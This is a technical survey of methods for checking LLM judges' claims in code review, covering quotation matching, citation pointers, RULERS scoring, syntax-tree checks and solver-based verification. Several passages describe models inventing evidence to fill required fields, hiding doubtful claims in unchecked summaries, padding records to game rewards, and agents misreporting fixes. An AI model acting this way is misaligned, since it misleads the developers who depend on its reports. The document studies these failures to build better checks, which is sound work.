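| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% |

VeriScore's claims were almost always faithful, but they missed nearly half the details. Claimify is Metropolitansky and Larson's own method. GPT-4o split the text into claims and also did most of the measuring, though the researchers agreed with 97% of the coverage labels they reviewed by hand.

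Claimify also doesn't split a sentence when readers probably wouldn't agree on its meaning. This avoids inventing an interpretation but also discards the clear parts of the sentence. With a judge's report, it would be safer to keep the sentence and mark it as ambiguous. If every record also identifies its source sentence, a program can list the sentences that have no record.

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports fewer faults. Two researchers checked 410 claims by hand and found one misstatement, 13 claims that needed missing context and three omissions. But criticism is probably harder to split than plain exposition, because much of it is implicit. For example, the question "Why doesn't `find_item` use a parameterised query?" implies that the function doesn't use one, when in fact it does.

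In *ReviewScore*, Ryu, Jang and colleagues (2025) found that a model mostly failed when asked directly for the stated and unstated premises of a reviewer's argument. They added a logic solver to test whether the conclusion followed from the premises, and a model to test whether the premises matched the original. The model extracting the premises got up to ten rounds of feedback. Every argument then passed the logic test, and people rated the faithfulness of the results at 4.5 out of 5.

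### Asking the judge or splitting its prose

A developer can ask the judge to write the records itself or have another model extract them from the judge's prose. The judge can attach evidence while it still has access to the file and its tool results, but the other model can't recover a line number that the judge never gave.

However, asking the judge for records adds a task to the evaluation. *Runtime Burden Allocation for Structured LLM Routing in Agentic Expert Systems* (2026) argues that some errors may occur because a model has to make a decision and format it at the same time. Correctly formatted records can also contain wrong values. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), nearly all models could produce valid JSON, but the best one got only 83.0% of the values right on text.

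A separate splitter lets the judge write normally but can alter the claims. In *SLOT*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to turn other models' prose into structured records. Its output matched the required format 99.5% of the time, with a content similarity of 94.0%. High similarity doesn't rule out an important change. For example, replacing "three" with "two" in A2 barely alters the text but makes a false claim true.

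Researchers differ on whether to give the splitter the artifact. Ryu and colleagues supplied the paper to preserve context, while Song and colleagues withheld it, which kept costs down. Withholding it likely also helps here, because a splitter without access to `inventory.py` can't use the file to correct "five functions" to "four". The developer could also collect records from both the splitter and the judge, then look for claims that appear in the prose but not in the judge's own records.

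### Invented evidence in required fields

A judge required to give evidence for every claim may make some up when it has none, just to complete the record. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) tested this kind of pressure on 13 models by showing them a social media post with 12,400 likes but no text from any reply, then asking what people thought of it.

When GPT-5.5 answered in prose, it invented a reaction in 2% of trials. It never did so when a JSON format allowed "insufficient evidence", but it did so in all 40 trials when the format required an answer. Even with the option to decline, Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented answers in 90% of trials, and the nine open models did so in 60% to 100%.

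The type of field also affected whether models invented an answer. In another test, the models saw a support ticket for a phone call that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 invented the customer's mood in all 20 trials, choosing from a fixed list, but it never invented a quotation, using the free-text field to write that none was available. By analogy, requiring a line number may be riskier than requiring a quotation, because a model can't write such a note in an integer field.

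Usman expects the same behaviour in code review but hasn't tested it, so its frequency among judges is unknown. Allowing `null` in every evidence field is an easy precaution. Developers should also test whether their judge uses `null` by withholding the evidence and checking what the judge enters.

A checker can reject a true claim because the evidence attached to it is invented. If the format requires a line number for E and the judge fills in a wrong one, a checker that rejects the whole record loses the report's one useful finding. The checker also needs to check the fields together. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes invented references in which every field looks plausible but the combination matches no real publication. Similarly, a quotation must appear on line 21, not just somewhere in the file, to support a claim about that line.

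### Strong claims outside the checked fields

A judge may also put its safest claims in the records and its strongest ones in a summary that nobody checks. For example, it could file an accurate record for E, then write in the summary that the module has a critical security hole. Nobody seems to have directly measured how often judges do this, so the concern rests on reasoning about incentives. If training penalises false records but not false claims in the summary, a judge can avoid the penalty by moving a doubtful claim there.

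Two training studies offer indirect support. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) examines training that rewards a model for declaring code correct without proof, whether or not the code is correct. Models that were better at producing checkable proofs made fewer of these unproven declarations. Rewarding unchecked claims directly is a stronger incentive to make them than leaving a summary unchecked.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes a reward based on the number of supported claims, which a model can raise by adding true but irrelevant ones. A judge could similarly pad its records with statements such as "`inventory.py` imports `csv`". Splitting the summary too would expose the security claim to checking. Counting results separately for serious claims would make the padding less useful.

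### Why "unverifiable" must not mean "false"

A check needs at least three possible results: supported, contradicted and unverifiable. Akhter and colleagues label a claim unverifiable when the evidence is insufficient or ambiguous. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) adds a fourth label for conflicting evidence. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues use a yes-or-no rule for code review that groups contradicted claims with unsupported ones, which is enough for hiding bad comments but not for telling a developer what is wrong.

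The tool log contradicts C1 in claim C, but C2 can't be verified until someone runs the tests. Labelling C2 false would send a developer looking for test failures that may not exist.

Keeping the labels apart may also protect the final verdict from a checker's mistakes. Akhter and colleagues compared two models, one that labelled 35% of sub-claims "unverified" and one that labelled 16% that way. The first was much less accurate on the sub-claims (macro-F1 of 0.46 against 0.57), yet verdicts based on its labels were nearly as good (0.58 against 0.60) when each sub-claim had its own evidence. Akhter and colleagues attribute this to its more frequent use of "unverified", but its results varied widely between runs. It also caught only 4% of the false sub-claims, compared with 31% for the other model, so a checker that often uses this label can miss most false claims.

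## Checking quotations and line references

Quotations are the easiest claims to check, because a program can search the artifact for them. Claim B quotes a line of SQL that `inventory.py` doesn't contain, and a text search reveals this without any understanding of SQL.

The search needs some tolerance, because a judge may quote a real line but straighten its quotation marks or drop its indentation, and an exact-match search would flag that quotation as invented. If the search is too tolerant, though, it will accept quotations whose meaning has changed.

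### The algorithm

The program needs the quotation, the cited line number and the same copy of the file that the judge read. It then takes four steps.

1. Normalise the quotation and every line of the file in the same way: convert equivalent Unicode characters to a single form, make all letters lower case, and reduce each run of spaces or tabs to one space.
2. Search each line for the exact normalised quotation. If the quotation covers several lines, search runs of that many lines.
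3. If the search finds nothing, measure how similar the quotation is to each line and keep any line that reaches a stated threshold.
4. Compare the number of the matching line with the line the judge cited.

The Unicode conversion matters because characters that look alike can have different codes. A standard conversion, NFKC, turns a non-breaking space into an ordinary one and a joined "ﬁ" into two letters. It doesn't change curly quotation marks, so the program has to straighten them separately. It also turns x² into x2, which could hide a misquoted formula. Ignoring case is safe for most prose but riskier for code, since Python treats `Items` and `items` as different names. The program should therefore record whether a quotation matched before normalisation or only after it.

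A common measure for step 3 is the edit distance $d(q, t)$, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn the quotation $q$ into the line $t$. Dividing by the length of the longer text gives a similarity between 0 and 1:

$$\text{similarity}(q, t) = 1 - \frac{d(q, t)}{\max(|q|, |t|)}$$

Here are the quotation in claim B and the real line 21:

```python
query = "SELECT * FROM items WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
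query = "SELECT name, quantity FROM items WHERE name = ?"
```

The exact search finds no match. Both lines are 57 characters long, and turning one into the other takes 28 edits, so their similarity is 1 − 28/57, or 0.51. That is below any reasonable threshold, and no other line is more similar, so record B1 is contradicted.

Line numbers are more fragile than quotations. In the listing of `inventory.py` above, one blank line separates the functions, so the query is on line 18. The saved file has two, the usual Python style, so the query is on line 21. A program that counted lines in the wrong copy would reject a correct reference.

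If the quotation is real but on a different line, the program should mark the line reference as wrong, give the right number and keep the quotation. The cited line also helps identify which occurrence is being quoted when the same text appears twice, as `return items` does on lines 16 and 29 of the saved file.

If the quotation appears nowhere in the text searched, the program can call it contradicted only if it searched the whole artifact. If it had only part of the artifact, the result is "unverifiable". An empty quotation needs its own rule because, in Python, every string contains the empty string, so a quotation field the judge left blank would otherwise match any line.

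### Why no threshold is safe

Line 27 of the saved file is `raise ValueError("quantity must not be negative")`. Suppose a judge quotes it without the word "not" and reports that the error message is backwards. Suppose it also quotes line 28, `items[name] = items.get(name, 0) + quantity`, without its spaces, which doesn't change what the code does.

| Change to the real line | Edits | Length of longer text | Similarity | Same meaning? |
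|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line 27 with single quotation marks | 2 | 49 | 0.96 | yes |
| Line 27 without "not" | 4 | 49 | 0.92 | no |
| Line 28 without spaces | 5 | 43 | 0.88 | yes |
| Line 21 as quoted in claim B | 28 | 57 | 0.51 | no |

No threshold can sort these quotations correctly, because the one without "not", which reverses the meaning, is closer to its source than the one without spaces, which is harmless. A threshold of 0.90 wrongly accepts the first and wrongly rejects the second. Lowering it to 0.85 accepts both, and raising it to 0.95 rejects both. At 0.97, the program would also reject the quotation with changed quotation marks.

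Longer quotations make this worse. Removing "not" and a space from a 400-character passage leaves a similarity of 0.99.

For code, a better fallback is to compare the tokens Python splits it into, here names, symbols and strings. Line 28 has the same 15 tokens with or without its spaces, so the reformatted quotation matches exactly. Removing "not" from line 27 changes the string token, so that quotation fails. For prose, the program can compare whole words and pass a quotation automatically only if no word is missing, added or different. Character similarity is still useful for finding the nearest real passage to show a reader.

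Judges also shorten quotations with an ellipsis. A program can split the quotation at the ellipsis and look for the parts in order, but "quantity must … be negative" would pass that test even if the omitted word were "not". The program should show the reader whatever the judge left out.

### Pointers instead of quotations

Another approach is to have the judge cite line numbers instead of writing quotations. The software numbers the lines beforehand and copies out whichever one the judge cites. The judge can still pick the wrong line, but it can't invent the text. If the judge in the example had cited line 21, the report would have shown the real query, including its question mark, beside the complaint about joined strings. A developer who knows SQL would have seen the mismatch.

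Numbering can also reduce false alarms, as Kumar and colleagues found when they made a judge cite numbered source sentences.

Anthropic's API offers pointers as a feature. According to Anthropic's *Citations*, the software splits each document into sentences, and Claude attaches citations to its claims in a fixed internal format. The software then converts each citation into the cited text and its location. For example, if a document reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue.", a claim about the grass would come with the first sentence and the character positions 0 to 20.

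The location is a character position in plain text and a page number in PDFs. Developers can also supply their own blocks, which the software doesn't split further. This suits code, where splitting into sentences makes little sense. Block numbers start at zero, so with one block per line, line 21 is block 20, which makes it easy to get a line reference wrong.

In a May 2026 version of its documentation, Anthropic guaranteed that citations contain valid pointers to the supplied documents, because software extracts the quoted text. Claude may still make claims without citations. Anthropic tells developers to check that every field they request has a value and at least one citation, since the interface ensures neither.

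This conflicts with the JSON claim records described earlier, because the response may contain few or no citations if a prompt asks for only JSON. Anthropic recommends asking for one line of text per field instead, then building the structured record in code.

There is little public evidence on how much the feature reduces errors. In the launch announcement, Anthropic quotes the head of Endex, which makes an AI agent for financial firms, as saying that "source hallucinations and formatting issues" fell from 10% to 0%. This is a customer's testimonial with no description of the test, and the figure combines two different problems.

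### Citations in transcripts

Pointers are especially useful when the artifact is a transcript, a record of an AI system's conversation and actions. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduces a tool that uses AI agents to test other models for bad behaviour, and describes a run on 14 models with 111 starting instructions. One conversation per combination would already make 1,554 transcripts. Someone reviewing a judge's findings at that scale needs a quick way to find the relevant passage.

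Inspect Scout is a tool for scanning such transcripts. According to Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner*, it labels the messages [M1], [M2] and so on, and its default prompt includes an instruction for the judge to name the relevant messages in its explanation, for example by writing that the assistant refused in [M2]. A function described in Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools* then turns the label into a link to the original message. When a transcript is too long for the judge's input, the tool splits it but continues the numbering, so two messages never share a label.

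A label identifies a whole message, which may contain hundreds of lines of program output. The link takes a reader to the right message, but checking a quotation from it still requires a text search. By default, Scout leaves out system messages, which usually contain the developer's instructions to the model. A judge with the default settings can't cite those instructions, and any claim it makes about them is unchecked.

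Docent, a similar tool from Transluce, lets a developer mark a text field in the judge's output as requiring citations to the transcript. The web interface turns the citations into links, but developers who use Docent from their own code have to run a conversion step. In the default format, Transluce requires citations in the explanation but not in the label, which only records whether the transcript matched the description. Developers can also give the judge just part of a transcript, such as the last five messages. The messages keep their original numbers, so the citations still point to the right place in the full transcript.

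### RULERS

The designs so far help a reader check a judge's reasons but do not affect the verdict. In *RULERS*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) make the score depend on whether the quotations are real. They tested this mainly on essays and summaries, which a judge scores against a rubric, a written set of criteria.

First, a model turns the rubric into a checklist of 20 items, grouped under a few traits such as organisation or use of evidence. The software locks the checklist and computes a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the text. The judge therefore uses the same checklist for every essay in a run and can't reinterpret the rubric partway through.

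Each item also has a type, which sets the evidence the judge must give. These examples come from the checklist for student essays.

| Type | Example | Required evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Local quote | States a clear position | A quotation from a numbered sentence |
| Span | Puts reasons in a coherent order | A passage from a numbered paragraph |
| Global diagnostic | Keeps an overall focus | A short assessment with supporting quotations |
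| Weakly groundable | Is readable enough for the task | No fixed quotation; lower confidence or a flag for human review |

The judge rates every item 0 (absent), 1 (partial) or 2 (clear). A program then checks that each quotation occurs in the sentence or paragraph the judge cited. To score trait $k$, it rescales the average rating to a number $\mu_k$ between 0 and 1 and converts that to the rubric's scale, which runs from 1 to $S$:

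$$s_k = \text{round}\big(1 + (S - 1)\,\mu_k\big)$$

If fewer than $m$ quotations pass the check, the program caps the score:

$$s_k \leftarrow \min(s_k,\ \tau - 1)$$

Here $\tau$ is the lowest score that requires full evidence. Suppose the scale runs to 6 and a trait's five items are rated 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1. Then $\mu_k$ is 8/10 and the score is 5. Suppose also that $\tau$ is 4 and the rules require two quotations. If the program finds only one of them, the score drops to 3.

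The cap only guards against undeserved praise. If a judge invents a quotation to justify a low score, the cap has no effect because the score is already below it. The count of failed quotations can still affect the final calibration, but that's a much weaker penalty. Most hallucinated claims in code review are complaints, so a code reviewer built this way would instead need to count a complaint only if the program finds its quotation.

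The last step is calibration. The software learns from up to 200 human-scored texts how to convert the trait scores and related signals into a final score, so that the judge's scores are spread out like the human ones.

Hong and colleagues trace the process on one student essay that urges readers to join a programme called the Seagoing Cowboys. The judge gave partial credit for spelling and grammar and quoted "oppurtunity of a lifetime" as evidence. If the judge had corrected the spelling, the search would have failed, and the quotation would no longer have shown the mistake. All eight pieces of evidence passed, and the final score was 4 out of 6, the same as the human score.

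### Agreement with human scores

Hong and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa. Let $O_{ij}$ be the number of texts that people scored $i$ and the judge scored $j$, and $E_{ij}$ the number expected if the two sets of scores were unrelated. Then

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}$$

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Because the formula squares the differences, a two-point error counts four times as much as a one-point error.

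On the student essays of ASAP 2.0, RULERS reached 0.71 with GPT-4o, compared with 0.35 when the same model scored directly from the rubric. Calibration could account for some of that gap, so the researchers also calibrated the other methods the same way, using 200 human-scored texts and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. One of them, CheckEval, also uses a checklist but doesn't verify quotations.

| Benchmark | Texts scored | Direct scoring | CheckEval | RULERS |
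|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | 7,421 student essays | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| SummHF | 1,038 summaries | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| DREsS | 1,979 essays by learners of English | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| WebNLG | 611 short texts written from data | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

RULERS was clearly better on both sets of essays. Its lead over CheckEval on the other two sets was about the size of the statistical error or smaller, so it may be due to chance. It also needed many human scores for calibration on the summaries. With only 50, it scored 0.28, below direct scoring at 0.36.

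Hong and colleagues tested what each part contributes by removing one at a time, again with GPT-4o-mini, on three of the benchmarks.

| Version | ASAP 2.0 | SummHF | DREsS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| No locked checklist | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| No evidence check or cap | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| No calibration | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.36 |

The evidence check and the cap together raise agreement with human scores by 0.04 on ASAP 2.0, 0.01 on SummHF and 0.05 on DREsS. Calibration raises it far more on all three. Without calibration, RULERS has lower agreement than direct scoring on ASAP 2.0 (0.26 against 0.43). Someone who only wants scores closer to human ones would get most of the benefit by calibrating on a few hundred human-scored examples.

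However, kappa measures only agreement on the verdict, so we can learn little about the reasons from this comparison. A developer who cares about hallucinated claims would want to know how many quotations failed the check and how many of those the judge had really made up.

Hong and colleagues warn that strict matching can also reject a valid quotation because of small differences in formatting, and unfairly lower the score. Short quotations suit some criteria better than others, since no single sentence can show that a long essay is coherent.

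Locking keeps the evidence rules the same from one text to the next, but the rules depend heavily on which conversion the developer locks. The researchers converted each rubric three times, and for the summaries, the number of items that called for a sentence quotation averaged about 12 out of 20, with a standard deviation of about 7. The method also uses more tokens, at about 4,800 per student essay against 1,400 for direct scoring.

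### Real quotations that don't support the claim

One item in the Seagoing Cowboys example covers whether the essay's reasons are in a coherent order. The judge gave partial credit and cited the sentence in which the student says people should join "for a few different reasons". The quotation is real, and the program accepted it. But the sentence only says that reasons will follow, so it isn't evidence about their order.

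The same thing could happen with `inventory.py`. A judge could quote line 21 accurately, give the right line number and still wrongly claim that the query is open to SQL injection. Every check in this section would pass. The quotation might make the false claim more persuasive, because a developer in a hurry may see a verified quotation and assume someone has verified the complaint too.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad et al., 2026) measures reference errors and content errors separately. In a reference error, the cited source doesn't exist or is cited with the wrong details. In a content error, the source doesn't fully support the claim. In one example, a model claimed that SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper it cited exists, but according to that paper, the answers should not change over time.

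HalluHard tests models' answers to users, not judges' reports. Fan and colleagues asked models questions about law, research, medicine and coding, then asked two follow-up questions in the same conversation, and told them to cite sources. For the first three subjects, another model extracted individual claims, looked up the cited sources and read the text, including PDFs. For the research questions, the table gives the share of claims with each error.

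| Model | Reference errors | Content errors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

With web search, both models cited mostly real sources, but many of their claims went beyond those sources. Even if every reference error from Claude was also a content error, at least 22.5% of its claims cited a real source that didn't support them. A checker that only confirmed that the sources existed would have passed all of those claims. Fan and colleagues think this is partly because models often can't open the PDFs they find and so can't check the details.

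These rates may not carry over to judges, because a judge usually has the artifact, while these models had to find their sources and answer deliberately hard questions. Both models date from late 2025, so newer ones may do better. But a judge that has the right line can still misread it, as happened with claim A.

Checking whether a source supports a claim is also harder than checking whether the source exists. On about 120 claims, Fan and colleagues' automated checker matched the consensus of two human annotators 97.0% of the time on references, but only 87.9% of the time on content. The annotators agreed with each other on 93.5% of claims for references and 92.5% for content. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) reports that models with similar overall accuracy at checking support still differ substantially in how often they reject good citations and accept bad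 ones.

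## Checking counts, names and program state by code

Claim A, "The file has five functions, three without docstrings", contains no quotation, so a program can't check it by searching for quoted text. A developer could instead count the functions in `inventory.py` with a parser, which reads the file the way Python does. Searching for `def`, the word that starts a Python function, would also count any `def` in a comment or a string.

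### Counting functions with a parser

A parser turns source code into a syntax tree, where each node is one part of the program, such as a function, an assignment or a string. Python has a parser in its `ast` module, and a few lines of code can check both halves of claim A.

```python
import ast

with open("inventory.py", encoding="utf-8") as source:
    tree = ast.parse(source.read())

functions = [node for node in ast.walk(tree)
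             if isinstance(node, (ast.FunctionDef, ast.AsyncFunctionDef))]
undocumented = [node.name for node in functions
                if ast.get_docstring(node) is None]

print(len(functions), undocumented)
```

`ast.walk` visits every node in the tree, and the first list keeps the nodes that define functions. `ast.get_docstring` returns a function's docstring, or `None` if there isn't one. The program prints `4 ['load_items', 'add_stock']`, which contradicts both A1 (five functions) and A2 (three without docstrings). Printing the names lets a developer confirm the result by looking at two functions.

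The same tree shows that B2, the claim that line 21 builds SQL by joining strings, is false. The value assigned on line 21 is a single constant string, whereas joining strings with `+` would produce an addition node. But Python has other ways to insert a name into a string, including f-strings and the `format` method, and each produces a different kind of node. A checker that looked only for `+` would miss unsafe SQL built with an f-string.

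### When the count depends on the definition

People don't always agree on what counts as a function. Take this short file:

```python
class Shelf:
    def add(self, name):
        def clean(text):
            return text.strip()
        self.items.append(clean(name))

def total(items):
    return sum(map(lambda item: item.quantity, items))
```

| What counts as a function | Functions | Count |
|---|---|---|
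| Only those outside any class or other function | `total` | 1 |
| The above, plus methods of a class | `total`, `add` | 2 |
| Everything that starts with `def` | `total`, `add`, `clean` | 3 |
| The above, plus unnamed `lambda` functions | `total`, `add`, `clean`, one unnamed | 4 |

The counting program would print 3 for this file. If a judge had reported two functions, a checker using that program would wrongly flag the claim as false, since many programmers would also say two. In `inventory.py`, all four definitions of "function" give a count of four, so A1 is false whichever definition the judge had in mind.

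Line counts vary in the same way. The saved `inventory.py` has 29 lines, 21 without blank lines, and 19 without docstrings too. The Unix command `wc -l` counts line endings, so it gives 28 if the last line doesn't have one. The word "documented" is also ambiguous. A judge might reasonably call a function documented because it has a comment above it, but `ast` discards comments and would report no docstring.

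The simplest fix is to put the definition in the judge's instructions. If that isn't possible, the checker can count under several definitions and reject the claim only when none of them gives the judge's number. Allowing several definitions makes a lucky guess more likely to pass, so the checker should record which one matched.

`ast.parse` may also stop with a syntax error if the judge reviewed a fragment of a file or code written for a different version of Python. The checker should then mark the claim as unverifiable.

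### Checking names and call sites

Judges also refer to functions, imports and files by name. Suppose a judge reporting on `inventory.py` claims that `add_stock` converts the quantity with `int`. In the syntax tree, the only call to `int` is inside `load_items`, but a text search would still find `int` in the file and seem to confirm the claim. A checker therefore needs to compare the function's call site, where the code uses it, with the place the judge gave.

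Imports need similar care, because "the file imports `csv`" and "a package called `csv` exists" are different claims. A checker can test the first using the syntax tree, but it has to look at the installed packages to test the second.

Maharaj, Munigala and colleagues (2024), in *ETF*, used names to check summaries of Java code that language models had written. Their method has four steps:

1. A parser lists the names in the code, such as classes, methods and variables.
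2. A language model picks out the code names in the summary.
3. A program matches the two lists. If a name is in the summary but not in the code, it flags the sentences that mention the name.
4. For each name that matches, a language model decides whether the summary describes it correctly.

The last step is necessary because a real name can come with a false description. In one example, a Java method called `getJobID` only returns −1, but the summary described it as connecting to a database, looking up the job and storing a `jobStatus`. Name matching catches `jobStatus`, which isn't in the code, but `getJobID` passes.

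Java experts labelled 411 summaries, and 130 contained at least one wrong description. The table compares the method's macro-F1 scores with those from giving a model the code and the summary and asking whether the summary is hallucinated.

| Model | Asked directly | With name tracing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.38 | 0.54 |
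| Mistral-7B | 0.24 | 0.41 |

The gains are large partly because the direct scores are poor. With 130 bad summaries out of 411, flagging every summary would score about 0.24, and flagging none would score about 0.41, which is better than GPT-4o did when asked directly. Name tracing also both adds the matching program and has the model consider one name at a time, so the gain may not come from matching alone. These models are also old, and a current one might do much better when asked directly.

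Maharaj and colleagues describe two common errors. The method misses the name of a Java class called `PreparedStatement` when a summary writes it as "prepared statement". It also flags accurate elaborations, such as a longer version of the code given as an illustration, because they contain names that aren't in the original code.

### Names that exist in the wrong place

A judge can also invent names in its recommendations. If a judge advised replacing `conn.execute` with `conn.execute_safely`, a checker would need the `sqlite3` documentation to find that this method doesn't exist.

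*Hallucination Inspector* (Tileria, Pârțachi and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker of this kind for Android code. It tests model-written code rather than a judge's report, but the lookup would be the same. The software turns the official Android specification into a table that lists every class's methods, including inherited ones, and what each method returns. It checks a chain of calls such as `f.g().h()` from left to right. It finds the type of `f`, confirms that this type has a method `g`, looks up what `g` returns, and confirms that the returned type has a method `h`.

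This catches errors that a plain search for names would miss. In one example, a model wrote code that called `setStreamType` on an object that builds audio settings. Android has a method with that name, but it belongs to another class.

The researchers had two models update 51 pieces of old Android code and labelled the results by hand. The checker found 73% of the pieces with invented names in one model's code and 90% in the other's, with no false alarms. An LLM judge, GPT-5-mini, found 67% and 56%, and between a third and a half of its alarms were false. The judge's test was stricter, because it had to give the right reason as well as the right label. Most of the checker's misses involved arguments of the wrong type, because it looks up a method's name and return type but not everything the method accepts.

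This approach suits Java because Java programmers declare the type of each variable, which Python programmers usually don't do. Nothing in `inventory.py` determines the type of `conn`, so a checker can't be sure which methods `conn` has without seeing the code that calls `find_item`.

Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, ran two standard Python tools, Mypy and Pyright, on code from six models. Depending on the model and the benchmark, the tools detected between 14% and 85% of errors caused by invented library features. The researchers then checked a sample of these errors by hand and estimated that such a tool could catch at most 77% on one benchmark, 70.5% on another and 48.5% on the last.

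The hand check also showed that the tools often flagged errors for the wrong reason. In the sample from the data-science benchmark DS-1000, they flagged 56.7% of the errors but only 37.6% for the right reason. On another benchmark, Odex, the figures were 19% and 4%. A checker for judges' reports should therefore compare the tool's message with the judge's claim. If a judge writes that line 9 calls a function that doesn't exist, and Mypy reports a different problem on that line, its message doesn't support the claim.

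### Ten claims about fixes

Checking names and call sites can also show whether someone made a change they announced. Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, did this on AITRAP, a platform where AI agents work on problems together. An account called `azone_god` proposes fixes to the platform's code, checks them and announces the results to the other agents. From 179 announcements, the researchers extracted ten claims that a particular file contained a particular fix, and applied three checks to each claim.

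| Check | Claims that passed |
|---|---|
| The file's last modification was no earlier than the announcement | 7 of 10 |
| The code for the fix is at the stated place in the named file | 6 of 10 |
| The announcement names both a file and something to look for in it | 8 of 10 |

The date check is a poor test. Someone who fixes a file and then announces it leaves a modification date before the announcement, so an honest claim fails. A later edit for some unrelated reason makes the same claim pass. The check on the announcement's wording measures only whether a reader has enough information to look for the fix. That leaves the check on identifiers and call sites, which four claims failed:

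- For two claims, the code was in a different file from the one named. One announcement named `mention_service.py`, for example, but the code was in `admin.py`.
- For one claim, the code was in a file with the right name, but in a folder that the search didn't cover.
- For one claim, the researchers couldn't reproduce their own result. The announcement named `config.py`, and the setting it mentioned is in `config.py`. They attribute the failure to some condition in their check that they never wrote down.

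The search folder and the unrecorded condition look more like faults in the checking than in the claims. Only the two wrong file names are clear errors by the claimant, and even then the fix may have been fine and only the announcement careless. The relevant code existed somewhere on the system in all four cases, so none shows that the claimant invented a fix. The researchers didn't run the code, so finding it doesn't show that it works.

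The study is also very small, and Lei and Lei ran both the platform and the checks. The claimant was reporting on its own work, which gave it a stake that a judge reviewing someone else's file doesn't have. They call `azone_god` an agent but disclose that one of them operates the account, so it isn't clear how many of the claims a language model wrote. The 40% failure rate therefore can't be used to estimate how often judges make false claims. The study is more useful as an example of how a checker goes wrong. Developers who build a checker should save the exact search, the folders it covered and a copy of the files, so that others can check whether a failure is real.

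### Running the code

The most direct test of claim E, "`load_items` leaves the file open if parsing fails", is to call the function on a file it can't parse and check whether the file is still open.

```python
from unittest.mock import patch
import inventory

with open("bad.csv", "w") as f:
    f.write("name,quantity\nbolts,ten\n")

real_open = open
opened = []

def recording_open(*args, **kwargs):
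    handle = real_open(*args, **kwargs)
    opened.append(handle)
    return handle

with patch("builtins.open", recording_open):
    try:
        inventory.load_items("bad.csv")
    except ValueError as error:
        print(error)

print(opened[0].closed)
```

The bad file has "ten" where a number should be. While `load_items` runs, the test replaces Python's `open` with a version that keeps a reference to every file it opens. The program prints the parsing error and then `False` because the file is still open after the function fails, which supports E.

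Without the reference, the standard version of Python would discard the handle soon after the error, closing the file. A test that only listed the process's open files afterwards would then find nothing and wrongly contradict E. The developer should also run the test on a valid file, where it prints `True`, which shows that the test can tell the two outcomes apart.

Whether a run reveals the fault also depends on the input. An empty file has no rows to parse, so `load_items` closes it normally, and a missing file causes an error before there is anything to close, so neither input would reveal the fault. One run that reproduces a fault is good evidence for it, but failure to reproduce it may just mean the input was wrong.

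To settle C2, the claim that all the tests pass, the checker should count the tests that ran as well as the failures, because a project with no tests also has no failures. The test program pytest returns exit code 5 when it finds no tests. Checking C1, the claim that the judge ran the tests, still requires the tool log. The checker should also run the code in an isolated environment, since the file under review may be harmful.

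### Turning an explanation into facts for a solver

Some claims about a program's behaviour are hard to test by running it, perhaps because it is too large to set up or the fault is rare. Another option is to check the judge's reasoning. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to translate an agent's written explanation into Datalog, a language of facts and rules. A program called Soufflé then checked whether the agent's conclusion followed from those facts.

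For claim E, a simplified version might look like this:

```
opened("handle", 11).
may_raise(14).
closed("handle", 15).

leaks(x) :- opened(x, a), may_raise(b), closed(x, c), a < b, b < c.
```

According to the facts, the function opens the file on line 11, may fail on line 14 and closes the file on line 15. The rule is that a file leaks if something can fail between its opening and closing. The solver derives `leaks("handle")` from the facts and the rule.

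An explanation needs two links to be sound:

$$\text{the code} \Rightarrow \text{the agent's facts} \qquad\qquad \text{the agent's facts} \Rightarrow \text{the conclusion}$$

Sistla and colleagues tested only the second and left the first for later work. If a judge invented the fact that line 14 may fail, the solver would accept it and derive the same leak. This is a serious gap for detecting hallucinated claims, because the checker is meant to find invented facts. A parser could fill part of this gap by confirming that line 11 opens a file.

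Their first experiment used 20 bugs in which a program read a variable before anything had set its value. A testing tool had already found the bugs, so the agent only had to explain them. It explained each bug five times, and people judged 88 of the 100 explanations valid. After one translation into Datalog, the solver confirmed 18 of those 88. When the researchers repeated the translation five times and combined the facts, it confirmed 36, which covered 13 of the 20 bugs. It didn't confirm any of the invalid explanations. It missed most of the other valid ones because the translating model left out facts that were in the text. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the number confirmed after one translation from 18 to 27.

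In the second experiment, the agent had to decide whether two pieces of code do the same thing. One pair differed only in the order of two conditions in a loop. The original checked whether a character was the end of the text and then whether its position was within bounds, and the revised version checked the position first. The agent called them equivalent. They aren't, because the original can read memory beyond the end of the text before it checks the position. The solver caught the mistake. These are the results for all 20 pairs:

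| | Solver agreed with the agent | Solver disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent was right (12) | 9 | 3 |
| Agent was wrong (8) | 2 | 6 |

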